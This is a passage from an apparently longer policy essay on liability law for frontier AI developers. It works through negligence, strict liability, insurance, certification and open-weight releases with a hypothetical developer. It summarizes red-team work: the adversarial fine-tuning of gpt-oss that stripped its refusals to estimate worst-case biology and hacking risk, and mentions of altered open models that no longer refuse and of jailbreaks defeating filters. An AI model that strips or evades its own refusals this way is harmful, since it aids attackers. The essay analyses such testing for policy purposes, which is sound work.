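The rules on causation can remove the incentive to overspend. Calfee and Craswell also found that if a company pays only for the additional harm its violation caused, uncertainty leads to too little care, never too much. The but-for test can have a similar effect. Suppose Corvane spends $40 million and a court later decides that it should have spent $60 million. The extra $20 million would have cut the chance of an attack from 2 to 1.5 percent, preventing only a quarter of such attacks. Unless the victims have better evidence about their own attack, they cannot show that the missing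 precautions probably caused it. Corvane can then expect to pay no damages, so it has no reason to spend more. If it had spent only $10 million, the victims would have a stronger case, because spending $40 million would have prevented 60 percent of the attacks.

A legislature could instead adjust the damages. With the lenient courts in the table, doubling damages would bring Corvane's costs to $50 million, $48 million and $60 million, so Corvane would choose the middle level. With the strict courts, cutting damages by 20 percent would also lead it to choose the middle level. But a legislature would need to know which kind of court it had, and developers and their critics would surely disagree about that.

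Extra spending may also go to the wrong things. Judges and juries can read a safety protocol more easily than they can measure a model's risk, so a developer may spend money on documents that look good in court before it spends on better filters. The exemptions for public information create a similar incentive, because a developer can strengthen its legal position by keeping copies of web pages, which doesn't make the model safer.

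### Developers that cannot pay in full

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a defendant with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. In his example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets is considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may also spend too little on making it safe.

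If Corvane has only $500 million, strict liability for a $2 billion attack gives it the same incentive to take care as strict liability for a $500 million one. Raising its spending on care from $10 million to $40 million then reduces its expected payments by only $15 million, half of what the extra care costs.

Shavell also found that this problem is less severe under negligence, because a company that takes proper care escapes liability completely. Under strict liability, care only makes liability less likely. If A is the amount Corvane can pay, in millions, it chooses $40 million of care under strict liability when

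10 + 0.05A > 40 + 0.02A,

or when A is above $1 billion. Under negligence with a known standard, it needs only

10 + 0.05A > 40,

or more than $600 million. A developer with $800 million would therefore take proper care under negligence and too little under strict liability. This is a point against the ARCH Act as a way to make smaller developers careful, though strict liability still gets more money to the victims.

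Economists disagree about how general this result is. Shavell assumed that care takes effort rather than money, so taking care doesn't reduce what the company has left to pay victims. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* concludes that when care costs money, strict liability produces more care than negligence does. That reversal does not happen in Corvane's case. Subtracting the cost of care from its assets changes the two cutoffs only slightly, to about $990 million and $610 million.

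Even the richest developers would face this problem in a large enough disaster. A legal cap on damages has the same effect on care as a lack of money. If the law limited Corvane's liability to $500 million, Corvane would spend $10 million on care even if it had $50 billion.

### What lawsuits did to medical implants

Nobody has measured how liability affects the care frontier developers take. The closest evidence about innovation comes from *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019), a study of companies that supplied materials for medical implants.

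Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its product failed in many patients. Patients then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's polymer, and the company's total revenue from the implants was a few thousand dollars. Silicone suppliers faced similar suits over breast implants.

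DuPont stopped selling materials for any permanent implants, and several other large suppliers left the market. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants, so that they would measure the effect on products that had not failed. After 1990, the average implant category produced 0.56 fewer patents a year than the comparison predicted. Without the lawsuits it would have produced about 1.54, so the decline was

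0.56 ÷ 1.54 = 36 percent.

The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990. American implant companies also patented less relative to foreign ones, which had easier access to other suppliers. This suggests that the loss of supplies mattered, and that the decline was not simply due to patients becoming afraid of implants. The suppliers' own work on polymers did not decline.

In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they did not help design or make the implants. Implant patenting recovered afterward, though Galasso and Luo present this part of their analysis only as an illustration. They estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any benefit from safer products.

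They name AI as a field where the same thing could happen, because the harms are hard to predict and many start-ups would go bankrupt if they had to pay damages. Like DuPont, a frontier developer sells one general-purpose input to many industries. If a medical start-up brings Corvane little revenue and a large risk of lawsuits, Corvane may refuse to serve it. The ARCH Act could encourage this because it makes the developer liable and exempts independent businesses that build on the model, whereas for implants Congress protected the suppliers of materials and left the manufacturers liable.

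But the comparison is weaker as an argument for exempting developers. DuPont sold a raw material and could do little to make a jaw implant safer, whereas Corvane designs its model's behavior and can repair the filter. DuPont could also give up implants at almost no cost, while a frontier developer that withdrew from every risky use would have little left to sell. And because DuPont kept winning, much of its trouble was the cost of defending itself. Dismissing weak claims quickly would have reduced that cost without protecting careless suppliers. The study also counts patents, which do not show whether anyone took more care.

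### When the manufacturer itself is sued

A later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), followed 45 leading medical device manufacturers from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a major set of lawsuits, which took about seven years on average, it was roughly 40 percent less likely to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration for approval of a new product in the same category. Applications from other companies selling that kind of device also fell, but by less.

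Applications recovered soon after the litigation ended. The litigation did not affect other product categories, and patenting did not decline. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were also safer than earlier ones. This is the best evidence here that lawsuits can improve care, but unlike frontier developers, these companies also had to satisfy a federal safety regulator.

An AI developer that held back a product for seven years would miss many generations of models. Lawsuits can also delay improvements, because in some states a plaintiff can use a design change as evidence that the old design was defective. Galasso and Luo report that lawyers advise manufacturers to think carefully before redesigning a product during litigation. That would be bad advice for Corvane's hacking filter, because every week of delay gives another user like Dunn a chance to do harm.

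Until 2019, the agency kept some accident reports for 100 kinds of device out of its public database. Galasso and Luo found that the availability of such reports significantly affected whether companies were sued. SB 53 keeps incident reports secret, which may encourage honest reporting but probably also reduces the pressure from lawsuits.

Older research does not support a general claim that liability stops innovation. Galasso and Luo cite a 1993 study in which large American companies with higher liability insurance costs also spent more on research relative to their size. In their own earlier work, device patenting fell in states that had reduced doctors' malpractice liability, perhaps because doctors there had less reason to want safer equipment. The implant case shows that liability can do serious damage when it falls on a supplier that earns almost nothing from the risky product and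 can easily leave.

### What developers tell investors and what insurers will cover

Publicly traded companies have to disclose material risks. Microsoft, which builds and sells AI models, has warned investors in its annual reports that problems with AI could lead to liability. Such warnings are weak evidence of how much care a company takes, because they help protect it from suits by its own shareholders, and it can issue the same warning whether or not it intends to fix a weak filter.

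An insurer's decisions are more informative because it loses money if it misjudges the risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. Allen (2026) argues in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that the government should help build a stronger insurance market. Parekh (2026) writes in the technology newsletter *AI: No Section 230 for AI* that existing AI policies provide $9 million to $50 million of coverage each. The largest of these would cover 2.5 percent of the damage from a $2 billion attack.

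Law professors Sharkey and Abraham (2025) are more optimistic, predicting in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated. They note that many ordinary liability policies already cover AI harm without mentioning it, and that cyber insurance also started small before growing into a $16.5 billion business in the United States. Their prediction is plausible for ordinary injuries, where insurers can learn from many small claims, but less convincing for a catastrophe that has never happened. The new exclusions could also remove some of the coverage that policies now provide without mentioning AI.

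Insurance may not make developers more careful, either. If Corvane has $500 million and spends $40 million on care, full coverage of a $2 billion attack would cost at least 2 percent of $2 billion, or $40 million. Three quarters of that premium would cover losses that Corvane could not have paid itself. In Shavell's model, such a company may buy no insurance.

A state could make insurance compulsory. If the insurer can observe Corvane's precautions, it will charge $100 million, $40 million or $30 million depending on the level of care, and Corvane will choose the middle level. If the insurer can't observe them, it has to charge the same premium whatever Corvane does, and Corvane will spend only $10 million on care. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, reached the same conclusion about compulsory insurance in general. An AI insurer would therefore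 need people who can judge a developer's filters and tests, as well as actuaries. Shavell added that compulsory insurance can keep companies with few assets out of an activity even when they should take part.

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes that frontier developers set up a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, that would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research. The paper argues that courts are slow and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers instead of an expert investigation.

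A mutual insurer owned by frontier developers could monitor their care, because few people understand a developer's precautions better than its competitors do. If five developers shared losses equally, a $2 billion attack using one member's model would cost each of them $400 million, so the other four would have good reason to check that member's precautions. But five members are very few for an insurer, and the same jailbreak might defeat all their models at once. The members would also need to avoid violating antitrust law when they agreed on standards.

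*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) argues that the federal government should make insurers estimate the cost of severe AI risks, as it already does for hypothetical terrorist attacks. The estimates would be rough, but a court could use several independent ones to estimate the probability in the negligence formula.

A developer that owes its victims nothing has no liability to insure, so insurance does not work well unless someone is liable. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, made this point to the state's advisers, who had suggested that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs of their risks.

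But more liability does not always help victims. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that the usual argument for strict liability ignores its effect on the cost of insurance. If strict liability makes an injury much more expensive to insure against, the people it protects could lose more from the added expense than they gain in safety. This objection is strongest for customers, who pay for a developer's insurance through higher prices. It is weaker for Ruiz, who never used the model.

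### Dean Ball's trade of certification for protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a different answer to uncertain liability, in which the government would license private organizations to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would be protected from tort claims over harm users cause by misusing their models.

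*Liability for Misuse of Models* summarizes the terms. The certifier would audit each developer once a year and could withdraw the protection from any that broke the rules. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent behavior. The government would audit the certifiers and could revoke the license of any that ignored violations.

Ball doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough, and he wants several certifiers to try different methods. He wants them to oversee the whole company instead of individual models, because developers now update models almost every week. That is sensible, but with updates that frequent, a yearly audit looks too infrequent. *Do AI Developers Have a Duty to Keep*, from Fathom, where Ball is a fellow, adds that lawsuits set the standard of care only after someone is hurt, and leave that decision to judges and juries without technical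 expertise.

The plan has no harm threshold, so it would affect far more victims than SB 3444's immunity. If Corvane were certified, Ruiz would lose her ordinary negligence claim unless she could prove that releasing the model with a known weakness was at least grossly negligent. Marek would keep hers, because she followed the chatbot's advice and did not misuse it.

Whether developers would join the certification system depends on the liability they would face outside it. Suppose certification requires $40 million of care and removes all liability for the attack. With the strict courts in the table, Corvane's best alternative costs $61.5 million, so it joins and reduces its care from an excessive level to the level that is best for society. With the lenient courts, its best alternative costs $30 million, so it stays out and spends $10 million on care, unless a certifier requires less than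 $30 million of care. Ball's plan therefore works best where developers already fear the courts. Where they do not, competing certifiers could be tempted to lower their standards to attract them. Ball includes safeguards against this, but they depend on a government that can tell when a standard is too low.

Victims could also be worse off even when the plan works. Under the strict courts, Corvane spends $60 million, and victims bear $28.5 million of expected harm after compensation. Once Corvane is certified, victims bear $40 million and receive nothing from the company.

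Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, supports Ball's market-based approach but still sees limits in its treatment of liability.

### The case for leaving it to the courts

Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that the main problem is the risk developers impose on other people, and that liability deals with it directly by making the developer pay. He rejects the view that liability should only fill gaps until regulation arrives.

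Full strict liability gives a developer a reason to use knowledge that no certifier has. Suppose Corvane has already spent the required $40 million when one of its engineers finds a $1 million change that would cut the chance of an attack from 2 to 1.5 percent. Under full strict liability, Corvane makes the change because it saves $10 million in expected damages. Under Ball's protection, the change saves Corvane nothing in damages until the certifier learns of it and requires it. In comments published by the Institute for Law & AI, Weil and Arnold also call such safe harbors risky because nobody knows how large the dangers are or how well the precautions work.

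Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, reply to the claim that courts cannot cope with systems nobody fully understands. They argue that a jury in a negligence case decides whether the defendant's conduct was reasonable, and can do so without tracing how a model produced an answer. Ruiz would show the jury the testers' report and the three-week fix, not the model's weights. The argument is weaker when the parties dispute whether an untried precaution would have worked, and Fathom's worry about inexpert juries is strongest in those cases.

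Abraham and Sharkey also oppose a single rule for all of AI, including a general immunity modeled on Section 230. They would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or special statutes depending on how the AI is used and what kind of harm it causes. That could fit each case better, but a developer of a general-purpose model may not know which rule will apply until the harm occurs. This adds to the uncertainty Calfee and Craswell studied.

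A legislature could also let a certificate count as strong evidence of care without ending the victims' claims. Suppose that, if Corvane spent $40 million on care, a certificate would lower the chance of the strict courts finding it at fault from 60 to 10 percent. Its expected cost would fall from $64 million to $44 million, so it would choose to spend $40 million rather than $60 million, and Ruiz could still sue over a weakness the auditors missed. With the lenient courts, the certificate would change nothing, because $10 million of care would still be enough.

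## Open-weight releases: responsibility after the developer loses control

An auditor or insurer can make a developer repair a weak filter only while the developer still runs the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, it cannot see what people ask the model, close an attacker's account or change the copies people have downloaded. It can publish a safer version, but an attacker has no reason to install it.

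Precautions before release therefore matter much more. Suppose Corvane's model has a weakness that creates a 0.1 percent chance each week of a $600 million attack. If Corvane runs the model on its own servers, releases it on schedule and installs a fix three weeks later, the chance of an attack in the meantime is about 0.3 percent and the expected loss is $1.8 million. Delaying the release would have cost $3 million, so a court could find that Corvane acted reasonably. If Corvane instead publishes the weights and people use them for five years, or 260 weeks, the chance of an attack is

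1 − 0.999^260 ≈ 23 percent,

and the expected loss is about $137 million. Skipping the same three-week delay would then be plainly careless. The fix would also have to change the weights themselves, because anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave out a separate filter.

Publishing weights also reduces the evidence available in court. Both sides in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits rely on chats stored on OpenAI's servers. When someone runs a downloaded model, only that person has a record of the chats, if one exists. This makes it harder for a victim to prove what the model contributed. It also weakens any claim that the developer ignored warning signs, because the developer had no way to see them.

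The developer can still warn users and ask hosting sites such as Hugging Face to remove dangerous altered versions, though these steps would mostly protect careful users. California juries can find a manufacturer negligent for failing to recall or repair a product it has learned is dangerous, so a court might expect a developer to take at least these steps.

### A stranger's version of Corvane's model

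Suppose Corvane spends $150 million on computing to train a frontier model called Heron and publishes the weights. Pell, a stranger to Corvane, spends $4,000 fine-tuning a copy to attack industrial computers and posts the result online. Two years later, an agent running on Pell's version without meaningful human oversight destroys $1.5 billion worth of power grid equipment.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have made Corvane plan for people like Pell before publishing anything. In the bill's final text, the duty of reasonable care and the ban on unreasonably risky releases also covered derivatives of a model, whether or not the developer controlled them.

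The shutdown duty was narrower because it covered only models and derivatives "controlled by" the developer. It would not have required Corvane to disable Pell's version, which Corvane had no way to do.

It is unclear whether Pell's version is a derivative. The bill counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. If the fine-tuning used more computing than that, the result is a new covered model and the fine-tuner becomes its developer. The table assumes that 10^26 operations cost $100 million.

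| Computing used for fine-tuning | Cost | Status of the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^21 operations | $4,000 | Not a derivative under the fine-tuning clause |
| 2 × 10^25 operations | $20 million | A derivative of Heron |
| 4 × 10^25 operations | $40 million | A new covered model with its own developer |

The first row looks like a drafting mistake, because it leaves out the cheap changes that strangers are most likely to make. The Attorney General could avoid this gap by arguing that Pell's version, running inside an agent, was a copy "combined with other software", which counts as a derivative regardless of cost. The state could also argue that Heron itself materially enabled the attack. If Corvane had failed to take reasonable care before release, it could have owed damages and a civil penalty of up to $15 million, a tenth of Heron's computing cost.

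Open release might also have extended the period in which Corvane had to file compliance statements. A developer had to send the state a signed statement every year while its model remained in public use. It could end that duty for a closed model by shutting the model down, but people may use downloaded copies of Heron for decades. Corvane could argue that the bill classifies even an unmodified copy as a derivative, and that the duty covers only derivatives the developer controls.

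### Release as deployment

The disclosure laws require less of Corvane. The FRONTIER Act text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines deploying a model as making it available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". California's SB 53 uses nearly the same definition. Publishing weights is therefore a deployment, so Corvane must publish its report on Heron by the time it releases the model's weights.

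The federal bill also covers developers that sell access to a model first and publish the weights later. It lists releasing the weights as an example of a "substantial modification", which requires a new report. That is sensible, because a risk assessment that relied on account bans and monitoring is out of date once anyone can download the model. But a change counts as a substantial modification only if it "necessitates" a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and the bill leaves the criteria to later regulations. A regulation stating that releasing weights always meets this condition would prevent a developer from relying on its old assessment.

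After Pell's version causes the disaster, the federal bill would probably require Corvane to report it to the federal government within 72 hours of learning about it. Corvane could object that the bill covers incidents involving a developer's own model and that this one is now Pell's. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would make Corvane compensate the grid's owner.

Pell might have duties too. The FRONTIER Act counts the computing used for both "the original training run" and any fine-tuning that a developer applies to an earlier model. Read literally, the Act would add Heron's 1.5 × 10^26 operations to Pell's $4,000 project, making Pell a frontier developer who must publish a report. Congress more likely meant to stop a company from splitting one large training run into stages. The bill could make this clear by counting only the computing that the same company or its affiliates paid for.

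Illinois's SB 3444 would instead have protected Corvane if the company had met the bill's conditions for immunity. The damage exceeds $1 billion and an agent acted alone, so the grid's owner would probably have lost its claim against Corvane. The owner could still have sued Pell, but it would have had to find him, and he might not have had the money to pay damages.

### Five years of strict liability

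The ARCH Act, a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, would make Corvane pay for the whole disaster. A separate clause on open weights would make a frontier developer strictly liable for "all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm" from any deployment of the weights, or any model derived from them, within five years of release. The act would exempt Pell because he never ran a training job of 10^26 operations, but the grid's owner could still sue him for negligence.

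Corvane probably could not defend itself by arguing that the harm was unforeseeable. People routinely publish altered versions of open models that no longer refuse dangerous requests, and a developer that releases a model with strong programming skills can expect someone to try hacking with it. The argument would be stronger if Pell's version had caused a kind of harm that nobody had connected with language models.

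The five-year limit depends on when the harm occurs. If Corvane releases Heron on January 1, 2027, it is liable for an attack in December 2031 but probably not for one in February 2032, even if the attacker downloaded the weights in the first week.

The clause fits awkwardly with the act's general rule, which already makes developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm from a frontier model, with no time limit or foreseeability requirement. Victims in year six could sue under the general rule and argue that the open-weight clause only added to it. Corvane would answer that a specific clause normally overrides a general one. If Corvane is right, publishing the weights gives it protection that a company with a closed model does not get. The drafters may have wanted to limit an otherwise endless liability, but they should say whether the clause replaces the general rule.

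### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer that expects someone like Pell can try to do what he would do. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers had usually measured how often a released model refused dangerous requests. That reveals little about what an attacker could modify the model to do.

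The OpenAI team instead fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and the altered model refused almost nothing. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least $1 million, far more than Pell spent.

They compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" danger level. For biology, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat o3 on one, by one point, and did worse on the rest. It scored about the same as o3 on tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Its hacking results were much weaker. It did not get through any of the simulated networks without hints, and extra training hardly improved its scores.

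The comparison with other open models was closer. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most biology tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. An exception was a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, on which gpt-oss clearly beat the other open models even before the extra training. On the SecureBio tests, the altered version scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models, so the comparison may exaggerate gpt-oss's lead. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier, and this conclusion contributed to its decision to release the model.

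In a negligence suit, these tests would be much better evidence of care than a low rate of dangerous answers. They would also have suited SB 1047's requirement to test for modifications. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used small training datasets and simple tools, so a skilled attacker might do better. Attackers can also use techniques invented after August 2025, and OpenAI cannot take back the weights.

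Most of the frontier-AI laws would not cover gpt-oss. OpenAI reported training the larger model for about 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which is far fewer than 10^26 operations. The ARCH Act might still apply, because it requires the developer to have carried out a 10^26-operation training run but defines the model by its capabilities. OpenAI could be strictly liable for a catastrophe involving gpt-oss, while a start-up that released an identical model without ever having done a run that large would not be.

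### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, tried to weaken the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the model's weights. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduced the model in October 2026 as a service on the company's own servers and promised the weights by November 4. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had noticed the model getting better at hacking as training went on. Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in a later stage. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

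Moonshot then tested whether models could exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. The table gives its results, as reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
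| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The new model would have improved on K3 by 57.2 percentage points without the removal, which reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. OpenAI saw a similar result in biology. It roughly halved several kinds of biological training data for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. Models apparently learn much of a dangerous skill from material that developers have good reasons to keep.

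Moonshot deserves credit for publishing a comparison with and without the precaution, which few developers do. But the numbers also show how little negligence law might encourage that precaution. Suppose Moonshot had skipped the removal and an attacker had used the stronger model. If real attacks resembled the test, then of every 100 attacks that succeeded with that model, about

100 × 81 ÷ 90.5 = 90

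would also have succeeded with the weaker one. The victims could not show that the missing precaution probably caused their loss, so Moonshot would owe them nothing for skipping it. A regulator could still require the precaution, since preventing one attack in ten may be well worth the cost.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested the model on simulated networks. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model matched Anthropic's June 2026 model on three new networks and was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. The removal therefore left Moonshot with a model about as good at these tasks as one of the strongest closed models from five months earlier.

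### How small additions raise the baseline

OpenAI and Moonshot both defended their releases by comparing them with models that already existed. A release that adds little may be harmless on its own, but a long series of such releases may not be, because each one becomes part of the baseline for the next.

Suppose every developer promises to release a model only if it raises an attacker's chance of success by no more than 2 percentage points above the best open model. If the chance starts at 4 percent, it can reach 20 percent after eight releases without anyone breaking the promise. Wallace and colleagues warn about this problem and recommend that developers consider a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds.

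The baseline for hacking has risen quickly. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 and found that it had overtaken GLM-5.2, the best open model at hacking in June 2026. K3 solved a third of the tasks in Moonshot's test. By late October, DeepSeek's open model had solved 85.7 percent, so Moonshot could publish a model that solved 81 percent without exceeding the best open model on that test. No later decision can lower the baseline. AISI called the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

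Moonshot used a looser comparison. Maier reports that the company wanted K3.1 Pro to remain behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Under that rule, open models can improve as fast as closed ones, with a short delay. The rule also treats a closed model as a substitute for an open one, although a closed model's developer can refuse a request or report an attacker.

But-for causation makes the problem worse. If someone attacks a hospital with Kimi, Moonshot can argue that he would otherwise have used DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek can make the same argument about Kimi if he uses its model instead. Both arguments may be true, and then neither company pays. As open models multiply, victims will find it harder to win a negligence case against any one developer.

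The exemptions in the state disclosure laws avoid this by not counting another foundation model as a public source. A law on open weights could similarly set a fixed limit, for example by requiring stronger safeguards from any developer whose model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon, regardless of what rivals have released. Such a limit is most useful before any model crosses it, because if five equally dangerous models are already free to download, blocking a sixth burdens its developer while adding almost no protection.

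### The predictions of 2024

Critics of SB 1047 predicted that it would badly damage open release. In August 2024 the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in Fortune that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate open-source developers, who would worry that a program they had built on might disappear. Eight California Democrats in Congress wrote to Governor Newsom that developers would stop releasing open models if they were liable for other people's misuse.

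Li's objection does not apply to the final text, because the shutdown duty did not cover copies outside the developer's control. The members of Congress had a stronger point. Although the bill did not make developers liable for all misuse, it required them to judge in advance what strangers might do with the weights, and a cautious company might have decided not to risk releasing them.

Since Newsom vetoed the bill, companies have published large models while subject to ordinary negligence law and California's disclosure rules, but these releases cannot prove either side right because the bill never took effect. Amazon released the weights of Ergo on December 1 and promoted it as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Mistral, a French developer, published the weights of its trillion-parameter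 Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Mistral has long promoted open models as a way for customers to run AI on their own computers and depend less on a single supplier.

Companies release weights largely for commercial reasons. Amazon rents out computers, so it can earn money when customers run a free model on them. A company may also give away weights to attract programmers or undercut a rival that charges for access. A company that withholds its best model may also have a commercial reason, which is to sell it, even if it cites the risk of lawsuits. Some companies try to get the benefits of both releasing weights and charging for them. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Moonshot published K3's weights with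 a restrictive license. A license can help a developer collect money from businesses that obey it, but it will not stop an anonymous attacker.

Researchers could separate the two motives by comparing models just above and just below a law's size threshold, before and after it takes effect. Suppose the share of models released with open weights fell from 30 to 15 percent above the threshold and from 40 to 35 percent below it. The law doesn't cover the smaller models, so the best estimate of its effect is the larger models' 15-point drop minus the smaller models' 5-point drop, or 10 points. But few models are close to the threshold, and developers might make a model slightly smaller to avoid the law.

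Strict liability would matter most to developers that earn little from their weights. Suppose a released model has a 0.2 percent chance each year of causing a $2 billion disaster. Over the ARCH Act's five years, the expected liability is about

5 × 0.002 × $2 billion = $20 million.

A company that expects to earn $50 million from related cloud services would still release the model, but one that expects to earn $5 million would not, even if researchers and small businesses would gain $200 million from it. This is the same problem as with the implant suppliers, and it is a better argument than the claim that liability would end all open releases. AISI, which worries about misuse, also lists private hosting, customization and safety research among the benefits of open models. Moonshot adds that they help defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review.

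The objection does not justify releasing a model without testing it. OpenAI had the means to test gpt-oss against a well-funded attacker, and a company that spends $100 million on training can usually afford something similar. A negligence rule focused on whether developers ran such tests and heeded the results would probably discourage fewer useful releases than the ARCH Act would, but the negligence rule would leave victims uncompensated when a careful developer turned out to be wrong.

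### Suing a developer in another country

An American rule also has less effect if the leading open-weight developers are abroad. The FRONTIER Act covers companies operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", and the ARCH Act would apply whenever someone could access the model from the state. But even if a law covers a company, the US Constitution allows a court to exercise power over it only if there is a sufficient connection between the company, the lawsuit and the place where the victim sues.

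In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a machine made by a British company injured a worker in New Jersey. The US Supreme Court held that he could not sue the company there, because it had sold its machines through an American distributor without specifically targeting New Jersey. In *Ford v. Montana* (2021), however, the Court held that a company that actively serves a state's market for a product can be sued there when that product injures a resident, even if the company sold the particular item elsewhere.

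If Moonshot sells subscriptions to Californians and its own service helps one of them attack a Californian hospital, the second case favours the hospital. The connection is weaker if Moonshot only put weights on a website and a stranger in another country altered them. The hospital would argue that the weights and the subscription are the same product. No court appears to have decided whether publishing weights worldwide counts as serving the market in each state.

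Federal law could make it easier to sue foreign developers in American courts. If no single state's courts have power over a foreign company, a court hearing a federal claim can consider the company's links with the United States as a whole. A victim who sues for negligence under state law cannot use this rule. The AI LEAD Act would create a federal claim and require foreign developers to name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers.

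Collecting a judgment against Moonshot may be harder than winning it. Chinese courts have enforced a few American judgments, but a victim cannot count on that, and would otherwise have to find money or property that Moonshot keeps in the United States. The government would have the same problem collecting fines. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer that fails to register owes $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which a company with no American assets could ignore. The government can also apply pressure in other ways, such as export controls, which may influence what a foreign developer releases but do not compensate victims. Constantin notes that in July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips.

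Victims may therefore look for an American defendant. EU law lets victims claim against a foreign manufacturer's importer, but the ARCH Act exempts independent companies that host or sell someone else's model. The Act does allow claims against an earlier frontier developer whose model contributed to the harmful one, including through distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

The act could make a developer liable for harm caused by a model distilled from its own, even if it never agreed to the distillation. According to The Decoder, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. If a court found this to be true and Kimi K3 caused a catastrophe, the victims could try to collect the full amount from Anthropic. Anthropic would argue that its contribution was too remote. It could also seek Moonshot's share from Moonshot,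 but suing abroad would be difficult. Limiting the act's distillation clause to developers that gave permission would protect companies in this position.
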